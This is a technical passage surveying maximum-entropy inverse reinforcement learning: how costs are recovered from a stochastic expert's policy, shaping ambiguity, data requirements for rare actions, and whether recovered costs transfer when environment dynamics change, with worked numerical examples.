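The best-known version of this idea comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions that still matches the expert's average features. If the transitions are deterministic, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of minus its total cost.

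Most later theory describes the choice one step at a time. The expert minimises its expected discounted cost minus a bonus, which is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities in each state it visits. The number λ > 0 is the temperature. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest value of this objective from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$. The expert's policy is then

$$\pi_E(a|s)=\exp\Big(\frac{V(s)-Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad V(s)=-\lambda\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

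The expert takes every action with positive probability. If one action's $Q$ is lower than another's by the temperature λ, the expert takes it about 2.7 times as often. The expert almost always takes the best action when λ is near zero and chooses almost at random when λ is very high.

Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents their explanation alongside the entropy version. Economists assume that a random shock changes the value of each action at every step, and that the agent sees the shocks and takes the best action. The choices look random to an observer who cannot see the shocks. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, the choice probabilities are exactly those above.

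### Inverting the choice probabilities

Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a)-V(s)=-\lambda\log\pi_E(a|s)$, and writing out $Q$ gives the cost:

$$c(s,a)=-\lambda\log\pi_E(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

This has the same form as the explicit formula for feasible costs, and the last two terms are again potential shaping. The penalty is now $-\lambda\log\pi_E(a|s)$ for every action, whereas before it could be any nonnegative number on actions the expert never takes.

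Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not restrict $V$. For any function $V$, the formula defines a cost $c$ such that $c+\gamma PV = V-\lambda\log\pi_E$. The soft minimum of this expression over actions is $V(s)-\lambda\log\sum_a\pi_E(a|s)$, which equals $V(s)$ because the probabilities sum to one. So $V$ solves the Bellman equation for $c$, and Cao and colleagues show that no other function does. Counting the unknowns gives a consistent result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ costs, the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and the remaining $n$ are the values of $V$.

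Without the entropy bonus, an optimal policy usually puts all its probability on one action in each state. As the cost changes gradually, the policy keeps choosing that action until another becomes better, then switches abruptly. Observing the action therefore shows which one is best but not by how much. With the bonus, the policy chooses randomly, which is more informative because the probabilities change continuously with the differences in value between actions.

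In the first two-state example, $a_1$ always leads to $G$, $a_2$ always leads to $B$, and the cost depends only on the state. A deterministic expert's complete policy showed only that $c(G)\le c(B)$. Now suppose that γ = 0.9, λ = 1, and the expert takes $a_1$ 71% of the time. The log-ratio of the two action probabilities is 0.9, and it must equal $\gamma\,(V(B)-V(G))$, so $V(B)-V(G)=1$. Each action leads to the same state whether the expert starts in $G$ or $B$, so $V(B)-V(G)=c(B)-c(G)$. Therefore $B$ costs 1 more than $G$.

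Requiring a state-only cost also removes the shaping in this example. In general, Cao and colleagues show that a state-only cost explains the policy exactly when some $V$ satisfies

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi_E(a_0|s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a_0)-P(s'|s,a)\big)V(s')$$

for every state and action, where $a_0$ is any fixed reference action. If $V$ is unique up to a constant, so is the cost. The equation can also fail, which makes the assumption testable. An expert who takes $a_1$ 71% of the time in $G$ but 60% of the time in $B$ fits no state-only cost.

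A fixed number of steps can also help. If the cost is the same at every step and the learner knows the terminal cost, the way the policy changes as the end approaches may determine the cost up to a constant. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, with three states and deterministic moves, seven steps are enough. They also observe that many methods that follow Ziebart and colleagues tacitly assume the expert reacts only to immediate costs. This amounts to choosing a constant $V$, which is as consistent with the policy as any other $V$.

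### Planning with the inverted cost

If the learner knows the expert's policy and the temperature exactly, all the true costs that remain possible differ only by shaping, so every policy has the same regret under each of them. Any of these costs therefore satisfies claim (c) with $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon$, for every near-optimal policy and every consistent true cost, in the environment of the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves the underlying fact that all consistent rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies. The simplest choice, $V=0$, gives $\hat c=-\lambda\log\pi_E$, which a learner can compute without knowing the transition probabilities.

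This cost comes entirely from the expert's policy, as does the charge of 1 for every departure from a deterministic expert, but optimising it does not copy the expert. Suppose λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that going left costs 0.5 and leads to a room with two free exits, while going right is free and leads to a room with one. Any exit ends the task. The expert goes left 53% of the time because the entropy bonus favours the room with two exits, so copying its most frequent action would cost 0.5 more than necessary.

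Under $-\log\pi_E$, going left costs 0.633 and the exit that follows costs 0.693, for a discounted total of 1.257. Going right costs 0.757 and the exit that follows costs 0. The difference is 0.5, exactly the true gap, so a planner goes right.

If a planner optimizes the recovered cost with the entropy bonus at the same temperature, it reproduces the expert's policy. If it drops the bonus, it gets the ordinary optimal policy, which can be better than the expert's. In the one-state problem, where actions A, B and C cost 0, 0.1 and 1, an expert with temperature 1 takes them 44%, 40% and 16% of the time and has a regret of 0.20. The ordinary optimal policy for the recovered cost always takes A and has zero regret.

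The earlier conclusion that a cost safe for every feasible true cost can only lead to near-copies of the expert does not apply here. It relied on the possibility that the policy-encoding cost was the true one, which the choice model rules out by assigning a definite penalty to every action.

With finite data, the learner can only estimate the true cost. Suppose that after removing shaping, the estimate $\hat c$ is within $\eta$ of the true cost in every entry. Every policy's performance under the two costs then agrees to within $\eta$, so by the earlier bound, claim (c) holds with $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+2\eta$. For total cost without the normalising factor, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for $\hat c$ has regret of at most $\varepsilon+2\eta/(1-\gamma)$.

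The constant cannot be improved. If one action's true cost is 2η lower than another's, errors of η in opposite directions can make their estimated costs equal, and the planner may choose the worse action at every step. For the estimate $-\lambda\log\hat\pi$, η is λ times the largest error in any log-probability.

### Actions the expert rarely takes

Suppose a learner watches an expert choose between A and B 100 times, and the expert takes A 73 times and B 27 times. At temperature 1, the estimated amount by which B's cost exceeds A's is $\log(0.73/0.27)=0.99$. The standard error of this log-ratio of counts is $\sqrt{1/73+1/27}=0.23$, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.55 to 1.44.

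Suppose there was a third option, C, which the expert never took. Its estimated frequency is zero, so its estimated cost is infinite and the bound with η is useless. Adding 1 to every count makes C cost 4.3 more than A, while adding 0.01 makes it cost 8.9 more, so the estimate depends mostly on the smoothing rule. The sample itself gives only a lower bound on C's cost. With 95% confidence, the expert takes C less than 3% of the time, so C costs at least about 3.2 more than A.

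In a problem with one state, that is enough for planning. Overstating the cost of a bad action does no harm, as with the pessimistic costs of Zhao and colleagues. With more states, however, the action that is optimal without the entropy bonus may be rare, because the bonus draws the expert towards states with many tolerable options. The bonus totals at most $\lambda\log k/(1-\gamma)$, so that action has probability at least $k^{-1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is only 1 in 1,024 for two actions and γ = 0.9. A learner that assigned an infinite cost to every unseen action could therefore exclude the best one.

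The amount of data the learner needs depends strongly on the temperature. For the one-state problem with costs 0, 0.1 and 1, the table gives the approximate number of observed choices needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap between A and C to 0.01.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.5% | 34.2% | 31.3% | 6.1 million |
| 1 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% | 85,000 |
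| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% | 3.0 million |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0000002% | 14 billion |

Demonstrations are most informative when the temperature is of the same order as the cost gaps. At a high temperature, the cost barely affects the expert's choices. A highly skilled expert has a low temperature and almost never takes the bad action, so its demonstrations provide little information about the actions it avoids.

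### Fitting the cost by maximum likelihood

One way to use the inversion formula is to estimate the policy first and then the cost. A more common method fits the cost directly, by searching for the one whose regularised optimal policy makes the demonstrated actions most likely. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that when costs are linear in known features, this problem is the dual of maximising entropy subject to matching the expert's features. Their algorithm alternates one policy-improvement step with one gradient step on the cost parameters, whereas earlier algorithms solved a complete planning problem after every change to the cost.

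For linear costs, the gradient of the likelihood is the difference between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's. When it vanishes, Abbeel and Ng's argument applies to the regularised policy. If the environment mixes quickly under every policy and the cost model is smooth, the average squared length of the gradient after $K$ iterations is of order $K^{-1/2}$. The likelihood is concave for linear costs, so any stationary point is a global maximum. If a neural network represents the cost, the gradient may vanish at a point that is only a local optimum.

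If the true cost belongs to the class and the expert follows the choice model, an exact maximiser of the likelihood reproduces the expert's policy, and the inversion formula then recovers the true cost up to shaping. But the convergence theorem bounds only the gradient and the gap between the current policy and the regularised optimum for the current cost, not the error in the cost or the regret of the policy that is optimal for it without regularisation. The scores from the simulated-robot experiments in the original environment are also for the learned policy. With a single demonstration, the four-legged Ant reached 4,984 points, compared with the expert's 5,926.

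*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to learners who cannot interact with the environment. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from recorded data and plans in the estimated model, with an extra penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The data need to cover only the state-action pairs that the expert visits. If the expert visits $N_E$ state-action pairs and $S_E$ states, and costs are linear, on the order of $N_ES_E/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ transitions are enough to bring the likelihood within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum.

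If some cost in the class reproduces the expert exactly, the relative entropy between the expert's policy and the recovered one, averaged over the states the expert visits, is then at most $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. This controls the regularised optimal policy, but only the one computed in the estimated model with its penalty. To reproduce the expert there at temperature 1, the cost has to be

$$\hat c(s,a)=-\log\pi_E(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)V(s')-u(s,a),$$

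where $u\ge0$ is the uncertainty penalty. The cost therefore contains the penalty with a minus sign. A planner that used this cost in the real environment without adding $u$ back would find poorly understood actions too cheap, so the theorem doesn't give claim (c) for an ordinary planner.

### From the expert's suboptimality to its policy

For ordinary planning, claim (b) said little about a cost, because the zero cost satisfies it. The entropy bonus changes this. Under the zero cost, the regularised optimal policy is uniformly random, so an expert with any preferences is suboptimal. In general, the expert's regularised suboptimality under a candidate cost $\hat c$ equals

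$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\hat c}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\hat c}$ is the regularised optimal policy for $\hat c$, KL is the relative entropy, and the average is over the states the expert visits. For the expert who takes A 73% of the time and B 27%, the relative entropy under the zero cost is 0.11 per step. A cost that satisfies the regularised version of claim (b) must therefore have a regularised optimal policy close to the expert's.

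*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) bases its guarantee on this identity. Its algorithm, like that of Zeng and colleagues, takes one policy step and one cost step at a time, but it needs only finite trajectories from a simulator that can start in any state with any action. Costs are linear in features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most one, and the algorithm returns the average of all the costs it has tried.

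The proof relies on the cost changing slowly enough for the policy to keep up with it, and on gradient descent doing almost as well as the best fixed cost in hindsight. After about $1/\varepsilon^2$ simulated samples, the expert's expected suboptimality under the average cost is at most ε above the smallest value that any cost in the class achieves. By Pinsker's inequality, bringing $\pi_{\hat c}$ to within ε of the expert in every state requires suboptimality of order $\varepsilon^2$, and therefore about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, as long as the expert visits every state and some cost in the class explains its policy.

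Renard and colleagues measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. This is stricter than the distance in Viano and colleagues' theorem. If the only feature is a constant, all policies have the same cost and are at distance zero by Viano and colleagues' measure, even when their action probabilities are completely different.

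As stated, the result covers the recovered cost through the expert's suboptimality, and it covers the regularised optimal policy. The inversion formula extends it to the ordinary optimal policy. Let $p$ be the smallest probability the expert gives to any action, and let the two policies be within ε < $p$ of each other. Their log-probabilities then differ by at most $\varepsilon/(p-\varepsilon)$. Each policy determines its cost up to shaping, so the entries of the recovered cost are off by at most

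$$\eta=\frac{\lambda\,\varepsilon}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

Substituting this into the bound $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ gives claim (c) for a planner without an entropy bonus. It can be extremely demanding. In the one-state problem at temperature 0.1, $p$ is about 0.00003, and $1/\varepsilon^4$ exceeds $10^{18}$ for any $\varepsilon$ below that value.

The samples counted in the theorem are simulated. Its bound has a term for cutting the expert's trajectories short but none for the number of trajectories. The proof uses the expert's average features over all possible datasets, although the algorithm computes its weights from only one. With few demonstrations, there should be a further error roughly proportional to one over the square root of their number. For example, a single observed choice of A cannot reveal the 73% probability, however long the simulator runs.

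### Estimating the policy first

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses the inversion formula directly. It estimates the expert's policy from one long trajectory by penalised maximum likelihood. Among the costs consistent with the fitted policy, it selects the one with the smallest mean square, weighting state-action pairs by how often the expert visits them. This selection is an orthogonal projection, which cannot enlarge errors, so the error in the cost is at most λ times the error in the log-probabilities.

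If a model with $D$ parameters can represent the policy, the squared error in the cost is of order $\lambda^2D\tau/N$, up to logarithms, where $N$ is the length of the trajectory and $\tau$ is the number of steps after which the state of the process barely depends on where it started. Every policy in the model must give each action a probability of at least $\alpha > 0$, but the bound depends on $\alpha$ only through logarithms.

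Belomestny and colleagues also analyse policies with no fixed number of parameters. If the state has $d$ coordinates and the expert's $Q$ has smoothness β (roughly, β derivatives), the squared error falls as $N^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. They prove that no method can improve on this power of $N$, even one that knows the shaping function. For six coordinates and β = 1, halving the typical error takes 256 times as much data. Another algorithm handles unknown transition probabilities but introduces additional error terms.

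*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns the same idea into a method called GenPQR, which works with any classifier for the policy. The user selects a cost by specifying its average in each state under a reference policy μ. If this average is zero, the shaping function has to satisfy

$$V(s)=\sum_a\mu(a|s)\Big(\lambda\log\pi_E(a|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big).$$

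This is an ordinary equation for the value of following μ, with $\lambda\log\pi_E$ as the reward, and standard regression methods can solve it. A common special case fixes the cost of one anchor action in each state, such as doing nothing. In simulations with 40 actions, GenPQR's reward estimates had a mean squared error below 0.5, while those of an earlier method that learned only from the anchor action had an error above 4.

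GenPQR's error bound has one part for the regressions and another for the policy estimate. The second part contains the factor $\sqrt{2/p}$, where $p$ is again a lower bound on the action probabilities. In the one-state problem at temperature 0.1, this factor is 245. Belomestny and colleagues' argument replaces it with $\sqrt{\log(1/p)+2}$, which is about 3.5, so the large factor seems to be an artifact of the proof. The smaller factor is possible because rare actions, which have large errors in their log-probabilities, have little weight in an average over the expert's choices.

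Both analyses control the policy and the reward, but they measure the reward's error by this average. A planner may go where the expert rarely does, and the error there may be much larger. Let $\|e\|$ be the root-mean-square error after removing shaping, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which either the planner's policy or the best policy visits a state-action pair more often than the expert. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regret of the planner's policy in the original environment is at most

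$$\varepsilon+\frac{2\sqrt C}{1-\gamma}\,\|e\| .$$

In the one-state problem at temperature 0.1, $\sqrt C$ is 1.2 for a policy that always takes action A and 174 for one that always takes action C. The reward bounds therefore imply claim (c) only under a coverage assumption, and rare actions matter again whenever the planner might use them.

### What the choice model takes for granted

The formula for the cost contains the temperature λ, which cannot be determined from the expert's choices. Doubling every cost and the temperature leaves the expert's policy unchanged, so the data identify only the ratio $c/\lambda$. Assuming the wrong temperature therefore only rescales the recovered cost, but a planner's tolerance must be rescaled by the same factor. If a learner assumes λ = 0.1 when the truth is 1, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum for the recovered cost may be 0.1 from the true optimum.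 A bound in real units therefore requires knowing the size of at least one cost gap from another source.

A good fit is not evidence for the model, because Cao and colleagues proved that every policy that gives each action positive probability is exactly optimal for some cost, at any temperature. If the expert's randomness comes from a source the model doesn't assume, such as habit or a mistaken belief about the environment, the inversion still returns a cost, but not necessarily the true one.

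Even when the formula is right, the policy a user should want depends on how it is interpreted. An expert who values randomness for its own sake is already optimal, and in the original environment the recovered cost only reproduces the expert's policy. An expert who makes random errors would do better with the ordinary optimal policy. In the two-room example, an expert who reacts to hidden shocks can pick whichever exit is better that day, so going left may really be worth the extra 0.5. A planner that cannot see the shocks gains nothing from having two exits and should go right.

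Normalisation settles the remaining freedom in $V$, and the rule comes from the user. In the same example, suppose the user sets the cost of going right and of one exit in each room to zero. GenPQR's equation then gives $V=-0.757$ at the start, −0.693 in the room with two exits and 0 in the other room. The inverted cost of going left is

$$0.633-0.757+0.9\times0.693=0.5,$$

which is the true value. If the user instead sets the cost of going left to zero, going right costs −0.5. The gap is still correct, so both versions lead a planner to the same decision here. But suppose someone adds a third option at the start, waiting outside at a known cost of 0.2. The first version correctly makes going right cheaper than waiting by 0.2, while the second makes it cheaper by 0.7. If going right were then blocked, the first version would favour waiting over going left, and the second would favour going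 left. Observing the same expert in sufficiently different environments can determine which version is correct.

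## Using a recovered cost when the environment changes

A recovered cost that contains an unknown shaping term can lead to optimal behaviour in the demonstration environment, but the term may not cancel under other dynamics.

### A perfect cost that fails after a swap

Let γ = 0.9. From the start state, action 1 leads to state X and action 2 leads to state Y. The agent then stays in whichever state it reaches forever, at no cost. Action 1 has a true cost of 0 and action 2 has a true cost of 0.5, so the expert takes action 1.

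Shaping this cost with a potential of 1 at X and 0 elsewhere raises the cost of action 1, which enters X, by γ = 0.9. It also changes the cost of each step spent in X by γ − 1 = −0.1. These changes add up to −1 when discounted to the first step in X, or −0.9 when discounted back to the start, so the total for action 1 is still 0. The total for action 2 is still 0.5.

Suppose the two actions then swap destinations, while the planner keeps the shaped cost of each action in each state. Action 1 still costs 0.9 but now leads to Y, where nothing offsets that cost. Action 2 costs 0.5 and leads to X, which adds a cost of −0.9.

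| Total cost | True | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1, original | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2, original | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 1, swapped | 0 | 0.9 |
| Action 2, swapped | 0.5 | −0.4 |

A planner that uses the shaped cost takes action 2 and loses 0.5. Storing a separate cost for every triple of state, action and next state would let this term cancel again. But action 1 never leads to Y in the original environment, so the demonstrations contain no information about the cost of that triple.

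The size of the damage has a simple formula. Write $(P\Phi)(s,a)$ for the expected potential of the next state. Then

$$c+\gamma P\Phi-\Phi=\big[c+\gamma(P-P')\Phi\big]+\big[\gamma P'\Phi-\Phi\big].$$

The second bracket is a shaping term under the new dynamics $P'$, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The planner therefore in effect minimises the true cost plus an error of $\gamma(P-P')\Phi$, which is 0.9 for action 1 and −0.9 for action 2.

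If the potential varies by at most $W$ between states, and no action's next-state probabilities change by more than τ in total variation, the error is at most γWτ. The earlier bound then gives claim (c) in the new environment with $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+2\gamma W\tau$. For γ = 0.9, $W=1$ and τ = 0.01, the added regret is at most 0.018. But two costs in $[0,1]$ can differ by a potential with $W=2/(1-\gamma)=20$, which raises the bound on added regret to 0.36 for the same τ.

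### Watching the same expert in two environments

An expert who follows the entropy model at temperature 1 takes action 1 with probability 62% in both environments, but the shaped cost wrongly predicts 21% after the swap. A learner could check this prediction.

If the same expert's policy is known in two environments, any two costs that explain both policies must differ by a function that is a shaping term in both. Cao and colleagues used this to show that the cost is identifiable up to a constant if no non-constant function is a shaping term in both environments. They also found that in linear-quadratic problems, varying the discount factor is always enough to identify the cost up to a constant.

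Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the condition easy to compute. With $n$ states, let $E$ be the matrix that copies a function of the state to every action. Inverting each policy expresses the cost through an unknown value function, $V_1$ or $V_2$, and equating the two expressions gives a linear system in $2n$ unknowns. Adding a constant to the cost always shifts both value functions, so one degree of freedom remains. The cost is identifiable up to that constant if and only if

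$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma_1P_1\quad E-\gamma_2P_2\,\big]=2n-1 .$$

The swap example has three states and a rank of 4, one short of 5. Demonstrations from both environments imply that the potentials at X and Y are equal, which rules out the failure above. They don't determine whether an equal amount has been added to both actions at the start. The agent incurs this amount exactly once whatever it does, so it can matter only in an environment where the agent can return to the start or avoid it. Transfer to a given target therefore doesn't require full identifiability. It is enough that every ambiguity left by the training environments is also shaping in the target. Rolland and colleagues study this weaker aim as well.

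Rolland and colleagues conclude that no number of experts in different environments can identify the cost when part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions. For any function $g$ of the weather and any weather transition matrix $T$, the equation $V-\gamma TV=g$ has a solution, so $g$ is a shaping term in every such environment. This ambiguity matters only when someone uses the cost for an agent that can influence the weather, or move to a place with different weather.

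These results rely on the entropy model. An expert who always takes the best action reveals only that it is at least as good as the alternatives, but a learner can compensate by choosing the environments in which it observes the expert. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that arises because different rewards can express the same preferences from ambiguity due to too few experiments. A learner who may design any environment can remove the second kind, to within $\varepsilon$, using on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments for a reward on $d$ states.

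The logarithm is plausible because the learner can use binary search. Once it knows the best and worst states, it can offer the expert a choice in every other state between staying there and taking a lottery over those two. The expert's policy gives its choice in all these states at once, so each new environment halves the remaining interval of possible costs for every state.

### Restricting what the cost may depend on

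If demonstrations come from only one environment, an assumption about the form of the cost must take the place of a second environment. The best-known assumption is that the cost depends only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine used it in 2018 in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method meant to produce rewards that still work when the dynamics change. Rolland and colleagues found that a state-only cost can be identified from one expert under exactly the same condition on the dynamics as a general cost from two experts with different discount factors. In both cases, the matrix formed by vertically stacking the differences between the actions' transition matrices must have rank $n-1$.

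When the assumption is false, the recovered cost can be as misleading as the shaped one. In the swap example, the true cost depends on the action. A state-only cost can still explain the expert's behaviour by assigning about 0.056 to every step in Y, since $\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times0.056=0.5$. After the swap, this cost makes action 1 look worse by 0.5, and the planner again takes action 2. The expert's behaviour in the original environment can't reveal the error, because both costs explain it exactly.

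Knowing the cost's features reduces the ambiguity in the same way. The recovered cost can then differ from the true cost only by a weighted sum of features that is also a shaping term in every training environment, so fewer features leave less ambiguity. If the learner knows that the cost is a constant plus some amount for taking action 2 at the start, the original environment alone is enough to determine that amount.

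### Why a rank condition is not enough

A rank condition assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. With finite data, the most one can get is a cost for which the experts are approximately optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study this case in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a cost ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, the regularised optimal policy for that cost has regularised regret at most ε under the true cost.

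The counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, γ = 0.9 and temperature 1. State 1 costs 1 less than state 0. In the first training environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, the probability is 0.25 + β for action 0 in state 0, where β is small, and 0.25 otherwise. The rank condition holds for every β > 0.

Suppose the learner recovers the exact negative of the true cost. In the first environment the actions have no effect, so the expert acts at random and is optimal under both costs. In the second environment, the expert's suboptimality under the negated cost is at most of order β. With β = 0.01, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, while an expert optimal for the negated cost would take it 50.2% of the time. A learner would need to observe about 200,000 choices in that state for the measured frequency of action 0 to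 be two standard errors below one half.

The target environment is one where action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and any other choice sends it to state 1 for good. A regularised planner with the reversed cost stays in state 0 with probability 96% at each step, and its total regret is 4.81, or 0.48 with the normalising factor. (The paper prints a slightly different transition law for the target, but the number fits this one.)

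At β = 0, the two training environments have the same shaping terms, even though their probabilities are quite different (0.75 and 0.25), because the next state never depends on the agent's action. The size of the difference between the two sets of shaping terms is what matters, but the rank condition only tests whether they differ at all.

### From an angle to a regret bound

The shaping terms under $P$ form an $n$-dimensional subspace of the space of cost functions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two such subspaces through their principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines or planes. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Constant cost functions belong to both subspaces, so the first angle is always zero.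 The second angle, $\theta_2$, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

In the counterexample, $\sin\theta_2$ is approximately $0.64\,\beta$ when $\beta$ is small. The angle $\theta_2$ is 0.37 degrees at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 degrees at $\beta = 0.75$, the largest possible value.

Let $\mathrm{dist}_P(\hat c,c)$ be the Euclidean distance between the costs $\hat c$ and $c$ after removing the best-fitting shaping term. The proof relating the angle to regret has three steps.

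The first step uses the regulariser. The regularised optimal policy for either of the costs $\hat c$ and $c_{\text{true}}$ has a suboptimality under the other that lies between $\ell\,\mathrm{dist}_P(\hat c,c_{\text{true}})^2$ and $u\,\mathrm{dist}_P(\hat c,c_{\text{true}})^2$, for positive constants $\ell$ and $u$. The lower bound holds only with regularisation. Therefore, if the expert is $\hat\varepsilon$-optimal for $\hat c$, then $\mathrm{dist}_P(\hat c,c_{\text{true}})\le\sqrt{\hat\varepsilon/\ell}$.

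The second step uses the fact that the difference between $\hat c$ and the true cost lies close to both shaping subspaces. In the plane, two strips of half-width $w$ that cross at an angle θ overlap in a rhombus whose farthest corner is $w/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the centre. So the difference is within $\sqrt{\hat\varepsilon/\ell}\,/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ of a constant.

The last step applies the upper bound in the new environment. Removing a shaping term can only shorten the distance further, so for every transition law,

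$$\text{regularised regret}\ \le\ \frac{u}{\ell}\cdot\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)} .$$

In the counterexample, the factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is about 98,000 for β = 0.01 and 11 for β = 0.75.

The theorem covers a planner that keeps the entropy bonus and finds the exact optimum, but the second step gives more than that. It bounds the error in every entry of the cost, up to a constant, so an ordinary planner satisfies claim (c) with

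$$f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+\frac{2\sqrt{\hat\varepsilon/\ell}}{\sin(\theta_2/2)}$$

for every near-optimal policy and under any transition law. The price is a square root, so reducing the added regret tenfold requires an $\hat\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller.

The constants make both bounds useless as numerical guarantees. For two states, two actions, a uniform starting state, γ = 0.9, temperature 1, and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most one, the published formula gives $u/\ell\approx 6\times10^{17}$ with the usual entropy. This ratio grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$ because an action's probability can shrink exponentially with its cost. The ratio is about $9\times10^{11}$ with the Tsallis entropy, a bonus under which the probability of bad actions shrinks more slowly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether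 one can improve them.

They also give an algorithm that finds a cost for which all $K$ experts are $\hat\varepsilon$-optimal, using on the order of $K/\hat\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations from each. For two experts in the same small problem, with $\hat\varepsilon=0.01$ and a 5% chance of failure, the formula with explicit constants gives about 16 million demonstrations per expert.

With one expert, a cost from an unrestricted class cannot transfer exactly to all the environments near the original, as the same two authors had proved in 2023. Approximate transfer is still possible. If $D$ is the largest distance between two costs in the class and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, the regularised regret is at most

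$$4u\,\max\Big\{\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\ell},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\}.$$

More demonstrations reduce only the first term. The second term depends on how similar the environments are, and $\sin\theta_{\max}$ is at most proportional to the difference between their transition matrices. A large angle is therefore good between two training environments but bad between a single training environment and the target.

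### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A learner can often choose from a fixed list of environments, such as a robot arm with different loads, but demonstrations are harder to obtain. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the next environment by estimating how sensitive each environment's optimal policy is to changes in the cost. They compare this sensitivity with the information already collected and request a demonstration in the environment where the optimal policy depends most on parts of the cost that are still uncertain.

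Before applying the rule, the learner cycles through all the environments until its estimate is reliable. After $N$ demonstrations in total, the regularised regret in any target environment is at most of order $1/N$, up to logarithms, plus a bias. The bias comes from parts of the cost that matter in the target but no environment on the list reveals, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, both $\hat\varepsilon$ and the regret shrink only like $1/\sqrt N$.

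An environment can be informative even if the expert can't succeed in it. In tests with 100 random mazes, the rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in these mazes, which shows that all the reachable squares cost the same. Without the initial cycling, the rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that cycling alone reached with 100, but the theorem doesn't cover this faster variant.

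### Retraining a policy on a frozen cost

The direct way to test a recovered cost is to freeze it, train a new policy on it, and evaluate that policy under the true cost. A bad result from a competent planner refutes claim (c) for that environment. A good result, as in Viano and colleagues' first gridworld test, is weaker evidence because it concerns only one planner's policy and one true cost. Computing the score requires knowing the true cost, so these tests are mostly limited to simulations.

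The test cannot detect shaping if the retraining happens in the original environment. The shaped cost in the swap example would get a perfect score, and so would a cost that only encodes the expert's policy.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (September 2026). Their method fits a diffusion model, which turns noise into actions step by step, to the demonstrations. The model gives the change in an action's log-probability as the action changes, which determines the expert's action values up to an unknown offset in each state. The method then chooses the offsets and computes the reward from Bellman's equation, without alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy.

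Chen and colleagues froze the reward and trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used three sizes of PointMaze, scored by success rate, and Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm has four subtasks to complete. The eight baselines included AIRL, IQ-Learn and two versions of maximum-likelihood IRL. They present the scores as plots and describe their method's scores as the best or close to the best in most settings. Their method took 1.80 hours to train on the largest maze and 1.87 hours in the kitchen, compared with 3.05 and 3.33 hours for the fastest baseline.

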